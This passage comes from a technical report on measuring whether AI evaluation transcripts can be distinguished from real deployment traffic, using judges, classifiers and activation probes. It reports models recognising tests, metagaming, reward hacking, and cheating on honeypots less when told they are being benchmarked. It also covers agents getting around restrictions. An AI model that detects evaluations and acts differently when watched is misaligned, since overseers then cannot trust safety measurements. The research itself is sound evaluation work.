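Using the single ratings as scores avoids most of these difficulties. The evaluator rates each transcript on its own, computes the AUC and shuffles the labels to get a p-value, as with a trained classifier. A judge that rates real sessions as too likely to be staged does no harm as long as it rates staged sessions as even more likely. The clustering of ratings matters less if the evaluator can read the model's probabilities for its possible answers. In one version of their method, Ahlqvist and colleagues asked the model to answer A for audit or D for deployment and converted the probabilities of the two letters into a continuous score.

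### Real conversations that look like tests

Some real conversations look like tests to a model. Kissane and colleagues had Sonnet 4.5 compare real transcripts with one another, using ten Claude Code sessions, ten WildChat conversations with harmful requests and ten in which the user was in an unusual or vulnerable situation. Sonnet picked the coding sessions as more realistic most often and the harmful conversations least often. The pattern was weaker when Gemini 3 Pro was the judge.

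Williams and colleagues saw milder errors of the same kind. Many of the real ChatGPT conversations that their detector labelled as evaluations came from users who were informally testing the model or wanted help with school assignments.

If harmful conversations are equally common in both samples, this bias only adds noise. But if they are more common in the evaluation, the judge can do well by judging topic alone. Kissane and colleagues therefore also tested three harmless tasks, such as fixing a failing test, and found that real materials improved the win rate on those too.

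Comparing real transcripts with other real transcripts also shows what win rate to expect from a perfect simulation. By symmetry, the rate averages 50% if both sets are random draws from one pool, but a particular reference set can shift it. In the study by Lim and Neo, the source sessions won only 43% against other real sessions. The two sets had passed through different filters, and with only ten sessions, chance could matter too. Scenarios that the auditor built from scratch won 29%. The continuations won 42%, which is below 50% but close to the source sessions' rate. Length did not explain the result, since the rates were 44% and 45% after the researchers cut both kinds of transcript to equal length.

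### How much the judge matters

A win rate depends on the judge model as well as on the two samples being compared. Ahlqvist and colleagues had four Claude models each attempt 50 ordinary coding tasks in a basic simulation, then judge the simulated sessions against 50 real ones. The simulated sessions won 46.9% of comparisons with Claude Haiku 4.5, 31.3% with Sonnet 4.6, 21.8% with Opus 4.7 and 14.1% with Opus 4.8. An evaluator who used only Haiku 4.5 would have concluded that the simulation was almost at parity with real sessions.

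Each model judged staged sessions it had written itself, so differences in win rate could come from the transcripts as well as the judges. A smaller experiment by Kissane and colleagues suggests that the judge matters more. Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek v3.2 both judged the same twenty transcripts from one scenario, ten written by each model. The win rate depended heavily on the judge and little on which model had written the transcripts.

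Realism figures also go out of date as judges improve. With Sonnet 4.5, adding real materials raised the win rate to 32.8%. When Ahlqvist and colleagues tested the same materials on coding scenarios, with GPT-5.5 as both the tested model and the judge, the win rate stayed at 1% or less. Menon used the materials for the shutdown and monitoring scenarios, and the staged transcripts won none of 50 pilot comparisons with Opus 4.5, even in the favoured second position. The figures are not directly comparable because the studies used different scenarios, but a win rate from an old judge is poor evidence about a new model.

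Few researchers have checked these verdicts against an outside standard. Ahlqvist and colleagues compared their measure of voiced suspicion with human ratings of 65 transcripts, but they acknowledge that their realism win rates come from unvalidated model judgments.

### Why accuracy below one half is evidence of a difference

If evaluation transcripts and deployment traffic share a distribution, the labels are arbitrary, so no judge can be systematically wrong about them. On 100 independent pairs, 30% accuracy is then as improbable as 70%, and the probability of a result at least that extreme in one direction is about 0.00004. An evaluator could turn 30% accuracy into 70% by reversing every answer.

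A trained classifier rarely scores well below chance, because its labelled examples show it which sample is which. The earlier sections could therefore use one-sided tests, which reject only when accuracy is high. A prompted judge relies on its own assumptions about what an evaluation looks like, and these may be wrong for the samples at hand. For example, real users may paste in odd fragments that the judge takes for planted bait, while the auditor model writes smooth, plausible requests. The judge would then consistently label the real session as the evaluation, and a one-sided test would not reject even though the samples are easy to tell apart.

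The test with a prompted judge should therefore be two-sided. With 100 pairs and a threshold of 0.05, the evaluator rejects equality at 61 or more correct answers or at 39 or fewer. A two-sided test needs about 27% more pairs than a one-sided test for the same power against small differences. To detect a true accuracy of 60% with 80% power, the evaluator needs about 194 independent pairs. In the formula for TV, w becomes the smaller of the win rate and 1 minus the win rate.

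AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment*, a summary of the case study, concludes that models could not reliably distinguish the staged versions of ordinary tasks from real sessions. That conclusion is fair if the weaker models scored 47% or 48%. But if one of them scored 38%, that is as strong evidence of a difference as the 62% scored by another model.

A clearer case is an early experiment by Ahlqvist and colleagues, which used Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge and WildChat conversations as the real sample. Staged transcripts won 66% of comparisons at first, and 83% after the auditor had repeatedly revised its messages in response to Haiku 4.5's criticism. The researchers count this as a gain in realism, and Haiku 4.5 was also less likely to classify the transcripts as tests. As a two-sample test, however, the result shows the samples moving further apart, since the lower bound on TV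 rises from 0.18 to 0.42. An evaluator who wants the two distributions to match should aim for a win rate of 50%, not the highest possible one.

Accuracy can also be near 50% because results in different categories cancel out. A judge that correctly labels 80% of coding sessions and 20% of health conversations would score 50% on an even mixture, and the test would usually find no difference between the evaluation transcripts and deployment traffic. The evaluator can guard against this by choosing a few categories in advance and testing each one at a stricter significance threshold.

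### What each method can detect

A prompted judge estimates whether a model can recognise a test from what it already knows. When the judge is also the model being tested, this is close to measuring evaluation awareness. Ahlqvist and colleagues treat the suspicion a model voices unprompted as a lower bound on its awareness, and its ability to identify evaluations when asked as probably closer to an upper bound. Neither format reproduces the model's situation during a test, when it has not been asked to look for signs of an evaluation and has no real session for comparison. Menon leaves open which format better reflects the awareness that matters.

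The judge needs no training data, so the evaluator can use every transcript for testing. It can also draw on general knowledge to detect a flaw that occurs only once, such as a tool result that contradicts an earlier one. Its explanations can show the evaluator what to fix. Kissane and colleagues analysed the reasoning behind Sonnet 4.5's correct verdicts and found that real materials made it much less likely to call a transcript "too clean". It cited inconsistent tool results slightly more often, probably because the auditor struggled to keep track of a more complicated codebase.

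A trained classifier measures any difference between the two samples that it can learn from labelled examples, including differences that a model would not associate with testing. Suppose 30% of staged prompts contain the phrase "when you get a chance" and 2% of real ones do. Each prompt looks natural by itself, and a judge that sees one or two transcripts at a time cannot detect that the phrase recurs. A logistic regression on word counts would find it quickly. The same classifier would probably miss the contradictory tool result, because the words differ each time.

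An evaluator with enough transcripts can combine the methods by adding the judge's rating as another input to the classifier. The classifier then learns from the labels whether a high rating indicates evaluation or deployment, and whether this differs between coding sessions and conversations about health.

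## How the classifier's quality limits the conclusion

A poor classifier can miss a large difference between evaluation transcripts and deployment traffic, even when the evaluator runs the test correctly. It does not cause false alarms, however, so the classifier's quality mainly affects how much confidence to place in a result that finds no difference.

### False alarms and missed differences

An evaluator can trust a rejection even if the classifier is poor. If the evaluation transcripts and the deployment traffic share a distribution, shuffling the labels gives a valid p-value for any scoring rule that the evaluator fixes before looking at the test set. At a 5% significance level, the test then rejects equality 5% of the time, even if the classifier ignores the transcripts and scores them at random.

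If the classifier's scores are random, the test rejects only 5% of the time, even when TV is 1 and the two distributions do not overlap. Cheng and Cloninger explain that the power of a test comparing average scores depends on the difference between the two true averages relative to the noise in the scores. If the true averages are equal, adding held-out transcripts does not increase the test's power.

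Chen and Lei point out that a test can have useful power if its classifier detects just some difference between the samples. A mediocre classifier is therefore often good enough to reject the hypothesis that the two distributions are the same, but not to conclude that the total variation distance between them is small.

### Where the edge is lost

The optimal classifier's edge over chance, ε\*, is TV/2. Cheng and Cloninger give three reasons why a trained network falls short of the optimum: its family of functions may not contain the best rule (approximation error), it learns from a limited sample (estimation error), and the training run may not find the best fit to that sample (optimisation error). Applied to the edge, this gives

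ε\* − ε = (ε\* − ε_F) + (ε_F − ε_n) + (ε_n − ε).

Here ε_F is the edge that the classifier's family would reach with unlimited training data and a perfect search, ε_n is the edge of the rule in the family that best fits the actual training set, and ε is the edge of the trained classifier. An invented example with a TV of 0.30 shows how the losses can add up.

| Classifier | Edge | Loss |
|---|---|---|
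| Optimal | 0.15 | |
| Best in the family, unlimited data | 0.09 | 0.06 (approximation) |
| Best fit to the training set | 0.05 | 0.04 (estimation) |
| Result of the training run | 0.04 | 0.01 (optimisation) |

The evaluator can measure only the last edge. It shows that TV is at least 0.08, when the true value is 0.30.

The evaluator can recognise estimation error when the classifier does much better on its training set than on held-out transcripts and its held-out accuracy is still rising with more training data. To look for optimisation error, the evaluator can train the classifier from several random starting points and compare how well the results fit the training set. Approximation error is harder to notice because accuracy stops improving with more data and every training run gives the same result, just as it would if the classifier were optimal. The evaluator can find it only by trying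 other features or another family of classifiers.

Theoretical guarantees on how close a trained classifier comes to the best in its family are too loose to help. If a family contains N rules and the training set has n transcripts, then with 95% probability every rule's accuracy on the training set is within √(ln(40N)/(2n)) of its true accuracy. The true accuracy of the rule that fits the training set best is then at most twice that far below that of the most accurate rule in the family. For a million rules and 2,000 transcripts, this limit is 0.13, which is larger than most edges over chance that an evaluator would hope to detect. A family of a million rules is also tiny, since 20 yes-or-no choices are enough to define one.

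A toy case shows that the approximation error can be total. Suppose an evaluator records two features of each coding session: whether the code works at the end, and whether the user's last message is thanks or a complaint. Real users give thanks when the code works and complain when it fails, but a badly designed simulator does the opposite.

| Code | Last message | Evaluation | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
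| works | thanks | 0% | 50% |
| works | complaint | 50% | 0% |
| fails | thanks | 50% | 0% |
| fails | complaint | 0% | 50% |

The TV is 1, but half the sessions in each sample have working code and half end with thanks. By symmetry, the best-fitting logistic regression gives both features zero weight, so its accuracy on new sessions stays at about 50% no matter how many sessions it trains on. Another linear rule, which labels a session "deployment" only if the code works and the user says thanks, would be right 75% of the time, but fitting a logistic regression does not produce this rule because confident mistakes are penalized heavily. If the evaluator adds a third feature, whether the message fits the outcome, logistic regression classifies every session correctly.

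### Why more care cannot close the gap in general

No method can reliably estimate the optimal classifier's error rate, L\*, for every pair of distributions, so an evaluator can't count on avoiding the problem by estimating L\* directly. With balanced classes, L\* is ½ − TV/2, so the same limit applies to estimating TV.

Suppose there are a billion possible transcripts. In one world, the evaluation and the deployment traffic each produce every transcript with equal probability, so TV is 0. In another, a random half of the transcripts can occur only in the evaluation and the other half only in deployment, so TV is 1. The evaluator collects 2,000 transcripts from each source. In both worlds, the chance that any transcript appears twice is below 1%. Without a repeat, the evaluator sees 4,000 different transcripts in either world and can't tell whether a given one could also have come from the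 other source. Any estimate of L\* must therefore be badly wrong in at least one of the worlds.

A larger sample would solve this particular case, since repeats would appear. But Antos, Devroye and Györfi (1999), in *Lower bounds for Bayes error estimation*, proved that no sample size is enough in general. For any method of estimating L\* and any sequence of positive numbers a₁, a₂, a₃, … that shrinks to zero, however slowly, there is a distribution of labelled examples for which the method's expected error is at least aₙ at infinitely many sample sizes n. A method may still converge to the right answer, but without further assumptions nobody can say how many transcripts it will need. The theorem applies to transcripts because they are finite strings of text, which can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on.

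A one-sided conclusion is still possible. Donoho's *One-Sided Inference about Functionals of a Density* (1988) studies properties such as the number of peaks in a distribution. An analyst can say with 95% confidence that a distribution has at least three peaks, but generally cannot put an upper limit on the number, because there may always be peaks too small to show up in the sample.

Total variation (TV) distance has the same asymmetry. A 95% upper bound on TV that is valid for every pair of distributions would have to equal 1 at least 95% of the time in the world where TV is 1. Since the two worlds produce almost identical data, the bound would also equal 1 about 94% of the time in the world where TV is 0, which makes it uninformative. To get an informative bound, the evaluator has to assume something about how transcripts resemble one another, and the samples cannot fully confirm that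 assumption.

Janssen (2000), in *Global Power Functions of Goodness of Fit Tests*, showed that a test can also have high power against only a few kinds of difference. He considered tests of whether a sample comes from one fully specified distribution, and a set of "directions", meaning mutually uncorrelated ways in which the true distribution could depart from it. Let α be the test's false alarm rate, and let the *excess power* in a direction be the largest change in the rejection rate, relative to α, that a difference of size K or less can cause. Then

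sum of (excess power)² over all directions ≤ α(1 − α)(e^(K²) − 1).

If α is 0.05 and K is 2.49, the size of difference that a test designed for one known direction would detect 80% of the time, the right-hand side is about 23. Each direction with 80% power takes (0.80 − 0.05)², or about 0.56, of that 23, so no test can reach that power in more than about 40 directions. Across 10,000 directions, the average power cannot exceed about 10%, twice the false alarm rate.

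The limit holds at every sample size if the differences shrink in proportion to 1/√n. A larger sample lets a test detect smaller differences, but does not let it match the specially designed tests in more directions. The limit also applies to two-sample tests, because an analyst who knew one distribution exactly could draw the second sample from it. The evaluator's choice of features, classifier and training method determines which directions the test favours. Janssen advises finding out which differences a test favours and choosing a test that suits the differences expected in practice.

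### Differences that no efficient program can find

Some differences can't be detected in practice even with unlimited data, because finding them would take too much computation. A *pseudorandom generator* is a program that expands a short random key into a longer string that looks random. Suppose the evaluation software uses one to make a 256-bit identifier for each staged session from a fresh 128-bit key, while real sessions have truly random 256-bit identifiers. The generator can produce at most 2¹²⁸ of the 2²⁵⁶ possible strings, so TV is at least 1 − 2⁻¹²⁸, which is almost 1. A classifier that tried every key would almost never make a mistake, but trying 2¹²⁸ keys is infeasible. If the generator is secure, no program that runs in a practical amount of time does noticeably better than chance. Nobody has proved that secure generators exist, although modern cryptography relies on them.

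This missed difference would usually be harmless, because the tested model is also a program with limited computing time. The model and the grader together act as a classifier that picks out the prefixes after which the model misbehaves. The share of prefixes it picks out in each sample is the misbehaviour rate for that sample. If no efficient program can separate the samples, the two rates must be almost equal.

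Research on algorithmic fairness uses a similar standard, called outcome indistinguishability. As Chen and Lei explain, it requires that no classifier in a fixed class separates the two sources by more than a set tolerance. For an evaluator, the class would have to include the tested model combined with the grader, which is less demanding than finding the optimal classifier. But a two-sample test examines only the one classifier the evaluator trained, and a logistic regression on word counts can detect far less than a frontier model can.

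Secret information can also give the model an advantage over the classifier. Suppose the evaluation software marks each prompt with a code computed from a secret key, and the model learned the key in training. The model could then recognise every evaluation prompt, while a classifier without the key would do no better than chance.

### Classifiers that read a model's activations

The classifier can gain some of the tested model's abilities by training on the model's activations, the numbers the model computes as it reads a prompt. Computing activations, like any other processing applied to both samples, cannot increase the TV between them, but it can make a difference easier to find. For example, if the activations encode a mismatch between a user's complaint and the outcome, a linear classifier may be able to detect it directly.

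*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (August 2026) compared what six open-weight models represented internally with what they wrote. It started with 16 pairs of prompts. Both prompts in a pair set the same task, but one presented it as coming from a real user and the other as part of an evaluation. The average difference in activations between the two versions defined a direction for each layer of the model. The study then used this direction to score 100 prompts from MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to lie, and 100 from WildChat.

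At the best layer, the AUC was above 0.7 for every model, which implies a TV of at least about 0.23 before allowing for chance. But on 1,000 MASK prompts with three generations each, a language-model judge found no sign of evaluation awareness in at least 93.9% of each model's generations. A classifier that relied only on voiced suspicion could therefore identify at most 6.1% of the evaluation transcripts and establish a TV of at most about 0.06.

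The 93.9% depends on a strict scoring scale. A second judge, given a 0 to 100 scale and little guidance, scored between 57% and 67% of the post-trained Olmo models' generations above zero. The researchers read 80 generations that the strict judge had scored 0 and the second judge had scored 75 or higher. Only four explicitly mentioned an evaluation, so the second judge was mostly reacting to something else, such as a model reasoning about its assigned role.

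It is less clear that the activations represent evaluation itself. The paper acknowledges that the MASK and WildChat prompts also differ in topic, style and length, but argues that these differences are unlikely to explain the result because the 16 pairs used to find the direction were matched on all three. However, a direction found from matched pairs can still respond to topic or format in other prompts. MASK prompts often give the model a role and tell it what to conceal, which ordinary requests seldom do. Random directions scored close to 0.5, which shows that the chosen direction is unusual but doesn't show what it responds to.

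Results from one model, Nemotron3-49B, suggest that the direction does not track evaluation in general. When scores were averaged over all the words in a prompt, the model's middle layers gave an AUC of about 0.3. MASK prompts looked more like deployment than WildChat prompts did, although the cut-off, set on two other benchmarks, was based on the opposite assumption.

In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) used Llama-3.1-8B to test the effect of format directly. Devbunova trained the usual linear classifier on the model's activations from benchmark questions and real chat messages, matched for length, with 1,076 prompts in each set. Devbunova then applied it to two new sets: real messages that another model had rewritten as benchmark questions, and opening lines from a test of dialogue reasoning. Devbunova also trained a second classifier on all four sets,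 so that format no longer indicated the label. The table shows the share of each set that each classifier labelled "evaluation".

| Training data | Benchmark questions | Conversational test prompts | Real messages | Real messages in benchmark format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two usual sets | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.5% |
| All four sets | 98.5% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 7.2% |

The first classifier had learned to recognise the benchmark layout. Rewriting real messages in a formal academic tone, without changing their structure, had almost no effect on it. The second classifier's success is weaker evidence that the model represents evaluation as a concept, because all its conversational test prompts came from a single dataset and one model rewrote all the messages. The classifier could have learned to recognise those sources instead.

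An earlier study, *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2025), ruled out only cruder explanations. Its classifier used the activations of Llama-3.3-70B to separate test and deployment prompts with an AUC of 0.816, compared with 0.584 for prompt length and 0.598 for the number of special characters. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues also noticed that the prompts it labelled as tests were often more structured, and that it could misclassify real users' maths questions as tests.

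Format may therefore explain much of the separation in the usual comparisons, and the August study does not show how much of its result would remain if topic and format were held fixed. The two-sample test's rejection is valid either way, because a difference in format is still a difference between the two distributions. Activations are useful because they let a simple classifier detect that difference.

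### Planting known differences

Devbunova's rewritten messages suggest a practical way to measure what a test can find. The evaluator puts a known difference into one sample and checks whether the test detects it. This works as follows:

1. Take deployment transcripts that the main test does not use, and randomly split the users into two groups.
2. Label one group's transcripts "evaluation" and put a cue, such as the file name solution.py, into a chosen share of them.
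3. Run the whole pipeline from the beginning, including cleaning, training and the p-value.
4. Repeat this with new random splits, perhaps 200 times, and record how often the test rejects equality.
5. Lower the share step by step to zero, and plot the rejection rate against it.

When the share is zero, the test compares deployment traffic with itself, as in the earlier check, so the rejection rate should be no more than about 5%. With 200 repetitions, a measured rejection rate of 80% has a standard error of about 3 percentage points.

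Planting a cue also lets the evaluator calculate the optimal edge, which is unknown for natural differences. If the cue never occurs in ordinary traffic and appears in 10% of one sample, the optimal edge is 0.05.

Suppose the evaluator has 4,000 spare transcripts, each from a different user, and uses half of each group for training and half for testing. The classifier is a logistic regression on word counts. One planted cue is the file name, and the other is a pair of swapped tool results, such as a directory listing that shows a file before the agent creates it. The table gives the expected rejection rates for a classifier that always recognises the file name and guesses otherwise. The third column uses the count of extreme scores described earlier and assumes no false alarms.

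| Share of transcripts with the cue | File name, accuracy | File name, extreme scores | Swapped results, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 100% | 100% | 5% |
| 10% | 72% | 100% | 5% |
| 3% | 16% | 100% | 5% |
| 1% | 8% | 97% | 5% |
| 0.3% | 6% | 18% | 5% |
| 0% | 5% | 0% | 5% |

The accuracy test reaches 80% power only when the file name appears in about 11% of transcripts. Neither statistic would detect the swapped results, because swapping leaves every word count unchanged. The rejection rate would stay at 5% even if the evaluator swapped results in every transcript.

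Real curves would probably fall faster than these because the classifier may not learn a cue that is rare in its training set. The evaluator should therefore rerun the whole pipeline instead of relying on the power formula.

Planting cues in one group of transcripts can introduce other, unintended differences. When Devbunova first had messages rewritten as multiple-choice questions, some of the rewrites included answers. The classifier labelled 55% to 70% of these rewrites "evaluation", and 94% to 95% after Devbunova removed the answers. An evaluator can guard against such side effects by making neutral edits of the same length in the other group. If a language model writes the cues into one group, it should also rewrite passages in the other.

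The results apply only to the kinds of cue that the evaluator planted. Janssen's inequality limits a test's total power across unrelated directions, so high power in one direction does not imply high power in another and leaves less for the rest. A fixed file name is also easier to learn than most natural differences, which vary in wording and may depend on events many turns apart. The evaluator should plant several kinds of cue, including changes of vocabulary, layout, tone and the order of events, and vary their wording. Ideally, someone who did not build the classifier should choose the cues, so that nobody tunes the classifier to them.

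Missing a planted cue is more informative than detecting one. If the test misses swapped tool results at every rate, passing it is no evidence against errors of that kind. If the test detects the file name planted at a 1% rate, it could still miss a simulated user who never changes their mind, and the evaluator would have to plant that cue too to find out.

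## What follows when the classifier can tell them apart

When the classifier beats chance by enough to reject equality, the evaluator has a lower bound on the total variation distance (TV) between evaluation transcripts and deployment traffic. In the worked example, 60% accuracy on 2,000 held-out transcripts put TV at 0.16 or more. The rejection does not show that the tested model can recognise the evaluation, that it behaves differently there, or that the evaluation is worthless. Each of these claims needs its own evidence.

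### Two rejections from one detector

OpenAI's detector figures show how much two rejections can differ. Williams and colleagues compared GPT-5.2's real ChatGPT traffic with transcripts the model produced in simulated deployment and in six groups of conventional evaluations. A separate call to GPT-5.2 labelled each transcript as real traffic or an evaluation. Another monitor looked for metagaming, which is reasoning about how the model's overseers will check or score it.

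| Source | Transcripts (approximate) | Labelled "evaluation" | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real deployment | 300,000 | 5.38% | 0.12% |
| Simulated deployment | 224,000 | 5.12% | 0.076% |
| Scheming tests | 10,000 | 99.99% | 61.87% |
| Reward-hacking tests | 1,000 | 100% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench (public coding tasks) | 3,000 | 100% | 29.06% |
| AIME (competition maths) | 1,000 | 99.93% | 1.46% |
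| OpenAI-Proof QA (private questions) | 360 | 98.89% | 0.84% |
| MonorepoBench (private coding tasks) | 809 | 99.51% | 16.91% |

Among the conventional evaluations, the detector did worst on OpenAI-Proof QA, missing 4 of 360 transcripts. The lower bound of 0.93 on TV given earlier comes from this group, and it falls to 0.92 after allowing for chance.

For simulated deployment the gap is 0.26 points, but the samples are so large that it is still statistically significant. If the transcripts are independent,

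z = (0.0538 − 0.0512)/√(0.0527 × 0.9473 × (1/300,000 + 1/224,000)) ≈ 4.2,

which gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.00003. The 95% interval for the gap runs from 0.14 to 0.38 points. Some transcripts may come from the same users or conversations, and a design effect above about 4.5 would be enough to make the result non-significant.

Both comparisons reject the hypothesis that the two kinds of transcript have the same distribution. The first shows that they hardly overlap, and the second shows that the total variation distance between them is at least about 0.001. In the second comparison, the detector unexpectedly labeled real conversations as evaluations slightly more often than it did simulated ones.

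### Testing against a margin

An evaluator who can tolerate a small difference should test whether the difference is larger than that, because with enough data a test of exact equality will reject almost any evaluation. The *margin*, m, is the largest TV that the evaluator has decided in advance to tolerate. With balanced classes, a TV of m allows no classifier an accuracy above ½ + m/2. The evaluator therefore concludes that TV exceeds the margin only if accuracy on n held-out transcripts is above

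½ + m/2 + 1.645 × √((1 − m²)/(4n)).

With 2,000 transcripts, the threshold is 54.3% for a margin of 0.05 and 61.8% for a margin of 0.20. The worked example's 60% is above the first threshold but below the second. As n grows, the threshold for a margin of 0.05 falls towards 52.5% but never below it, so extra data cannot make a negligible difference fail the test.

Simulated deployment would not fail at a margin of 0.01 (one percentage point) on the detector's figures, because the gap is 0.26 points. A better classifier might find a larger gap.

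The margin should depend on the behaviour under study. Misbehaviour rates in the two settings differ by at most the TV distance between prefixes, so an evaluator who can accept an error of 2 percentage points can use a margin of 0.02. This approach is impractical for rare behaviours. Guaranteeing a rate to within 10 cases per 100,000 would require a margin of 0.0001, and an accuracy test would need about 620 million held-out transcripts to reliably detect a difference that small.

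A small absolute gap can also be a large relative one. GPT-5.2's reasoning explicitly mentioned an alignment evaluation in 0.018% of real conversations and 0.007% of simulated ones. The gap of 0.011 percentage points is far smaller than any practical margin, but the real rate is about 2.6 times the simulated one. For rare behaviours, the evaluator has to compare the behaviour itself in real and simulated conversations.

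### Whether the tested model can recognise the evaluation

A trained classifier learns from hundreds or thousands of labelled transcripts, which the tested model may never have had. The classifier can therefore rely on patterns that a model cannot detect from one transcript, such as a phrase that recurs across staged prompts. But the model may have information from its own training that the classifier lacks, such as the tasks in a public benchmark like SWE-Bench.

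OpenAI's figures are better evidence than a trained classifier's accuracy that a model can tell evaluations from deployment, because the tested model itself did the classifying and had no labelled examples. But the researchers asked it directly and let it read the whole transcript, whereas a model in the middle of a task isn't asked and has seen only part of the transcript.

In the table, the detector recognised all six groups of evaluations almost perfectly, yet metagaming ranged from 0.84% to 76%. Explicit reasoning about being in an alignment evaluation appeared in 26.8% of the scheming transcripts and only 1.2% of the reward-hacking ones, although the detector identified almost all of both as evaluations. Metagaming, as OpenAI defines it, also differs somewhat from recognising a test, because a model can metagame without considering whether it is in a test and can be wrong about how it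 is being overseen.

To check whether the model can use the difference that the classifier found, the evaluator can show it the same held-out transcripts without labels, cut off at the point where it would have to act, and ask how likely each one is to be a test. If the classifier's AUC is 0.90 and the model's is 0.52, the classifier is probably relying on a feature that the model does not associate with testing. The model might still react to that feature. For example, a more formal request can lead to a more careful answer even if the model never considers whether the request is real.

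### Whether the model behaves differently

Misbehaviour rates can be identical even when TV is 1, as in the earlier date-stamp example, so the evaluator has to look at behaviour.

OpenAI made this comparison for agents in November 2026. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied long tasks in which an agent meets a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and must decide how to respond. They compared success rates in safety evaluations with those in production situations that called for a comparable decision. All six models did worse in the evaluations. A developer who relied on those evaluations would have underestimated how safely the agents behaved in real use, whereas the usual worry is that models behave well in evaluations because they are being watched.

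The models' beliefs about the evaluation's purpose may explain the gap. The gap was largest in the models that most often misstated what the evaluation was testing. For example, an agent that mistakes a restriction for a test of persistence might try to get around it. Hsu and Arnesen then varied what they told the agents. Telling them only that this was an evaluation had no significant effect. Telling them the correct objective or an incorrect one shifted success rates substantially, in opposite directions.

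The intervention is good evidence that beliefs about the objective can change results. It is weaker evidence that these beliefs cause the gap, because the link between wrong guesses and larger gaps is a correlation across six models. Some of the gap could also be due to the evaluations posing harder decisions than the production situations chosen to match them.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment from the same month that used a honeypot, an environment built to tempt a model into cheating. Adding a line saying that the environment belonged to a benchmark measuring agent behaviour cut the cheating rate of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 from 34% to 7%, but that of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 almost never cheated in most of the honeypots, but it did cheat on an ordinary coding task with exploitable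 flaws.

The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. It may not conflict with OpenAI's result, since a model that reads a line about measuring behaviour learns that it is being tested and also gets a hint of the objective.

In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a discussion published by the research organisation FAR.AI, a speaker describes an earlier experiment in which researchers removed a model's reasoning about being evaluated and its covert misbehaviour increased. That evaluation had made the model look safer than it was, whereas OpenAI's agents had looked less safe than they were. But reward hacking stayed about the same when Kissane and colleagues made their coding scenarios more realistic. An evaluator whose classifier can tell the transcripts from deployment traffic therefore can't assume that the evaluation makes the model look safer than it is, or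 less safe.

Developers' reports do not always show how awareness of a test changed a model's behaviour. Anthropic scores its audit transcripts for signs, in the model's internal activity, that this awareness shaped a concrete choice. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, notes that 43% of transcripts from Claude Mythos 5.2 showed such signs, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, but that the company says little about whether the choices became safer or more harmful, or by how much. cheema distinguishes awareness from *evaluation invariance*. An invariant model behaves the same way whether or not it believes it is being tested, so it could recognise every evaluation without biasing the results.

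### Whether the evaluation is still useful

An evaluation that fails the test can still show that a model is capable of some behaviour, or help a developer find and fix a fault. Adversarial evaluations, for example, use prompts that are unrepresentative by design, so a classifier would probably separate them from ordinary traffic easily. OpenAI built such evaluations from failures it had seen in long-running agents, and reports that improving performance on them led to safer behaviour in production. It changed its training and monitoring at the same time, so it is hard to say how much the evaluations contributed.

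A mismatch matters more when the evaluator wants to forecast rates. Williams and colleagues compared deployment simulation with OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, real prompts selected because they made earlier models misbehave. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, the production rate of disallowed content about violent wrongdoing fell from 35.2 to 19.7 cases per 100,000 turns, but the failure rate on the Challenging Prompts for that category rose from 1.8% to 4.1%. In the 13 cases where a production rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the Challenging Prompts correctly predicted the direction 7 times and deployment simulation did so 12 times.

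WildChat can be used to test how much less accurate forecasts are when the prompts are older and come from different users. Its conversations are old and mostly short, so a classifier could almost certainly tell them from 2026 ChatGPT traffic. Williams and colleagues took 100,000 of them and had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write a new final reply. The misbehaviour rates differed from the real ones by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent traffic. If the true rate is 100 per 100,000, a 2.44-fold error means a forecast of 244 or 41, and a 1.75-fold error means 175 or 57. The rates from WildChat also correctly predicted, 63.9% of the time, which of two models would misbehave less.

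Those averages combine kinds of behaviour with very different error sizes. Sheahan and Carroll ran a similar comparison on five models and found errors about 37 times larger in six categories tied to agentic work, such as lying about tools, than in the rest. An evaluator could reasonably use WildChat to roughly forecast harassment or sexual content, but not to predict how an agent will report its work.

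A mismatch between evaluation and deployment inputs may affect the ranking of models less than it affects measured rates of behaviour. Sheahan and Carroll used GPT-5.4 to judge how models from four companies replied to 10,000 WildChat prompts. Eleven of those models also had scores from Petri, the tool for staged audits, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.973 even though the inputs were very different. One explanation is that both methods pick up general quality, such as how well a model handles uncertainty. In that case, we could learn little from the agreement about the rare, high-stakes behaviour that Petri's scenarios are meant to provoke.

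### Finding the cause

The evaluator can start by reading the held-out transcripts that the classifier scored most confidently, including those it misclassified. The explanations from OpenAI's detector often mentioned exam-style questions and requests for a solution.py file. Cues found in either way are only hypotheses, because a human reader may notice a cue that the classifier did not use, and a language model's explanation may not match what determined its answer.

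To check a hypothesis, the evaluator removes the suspected feature from both samples, trains a new classifier and sees whether accuracy falls. A new classifier is essential, since the old one may do badly simply because it relied on the removed feature.

Removing one feature at a time can miss cues that occur together. Suppose 40% of staged transcripts contain both an exam-style question and a request for solution.py, and real ones contain neither. The optimal classifier is 70% accurate. Removing only the file name or only the question leaves accuracy at 70%, so the evaluator could conclude that neither matters. Removing both lowers it to 50%. The evaluator can avoid this mistake by also training a separate classifier on each feature alone, which would be 70% accurate here.

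A small fall in accuracy is easier to detect if both classifiers score the same held-out transcripts. Suppose accuracy falls from 60% to 58% on 2,000 transcripts. If we treat the two accuracies as independent, the difference could easily be due to chance. But suppose the classifiers disagree on only 220 transcripts, with the original right on 130 and the new one right on 90. If the feature made no difference, either classifier would be equally likely to be right on each of those transcripts, and a split at least this uneven would have a probability of less than 0.01.

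The evaluator can also replace simulated parts with real ones. When Williams and colleagues did this with their tool simulator, each aid they tested appeared on its own to make the simulated sessions more convincing, and the gains appeared to add up.

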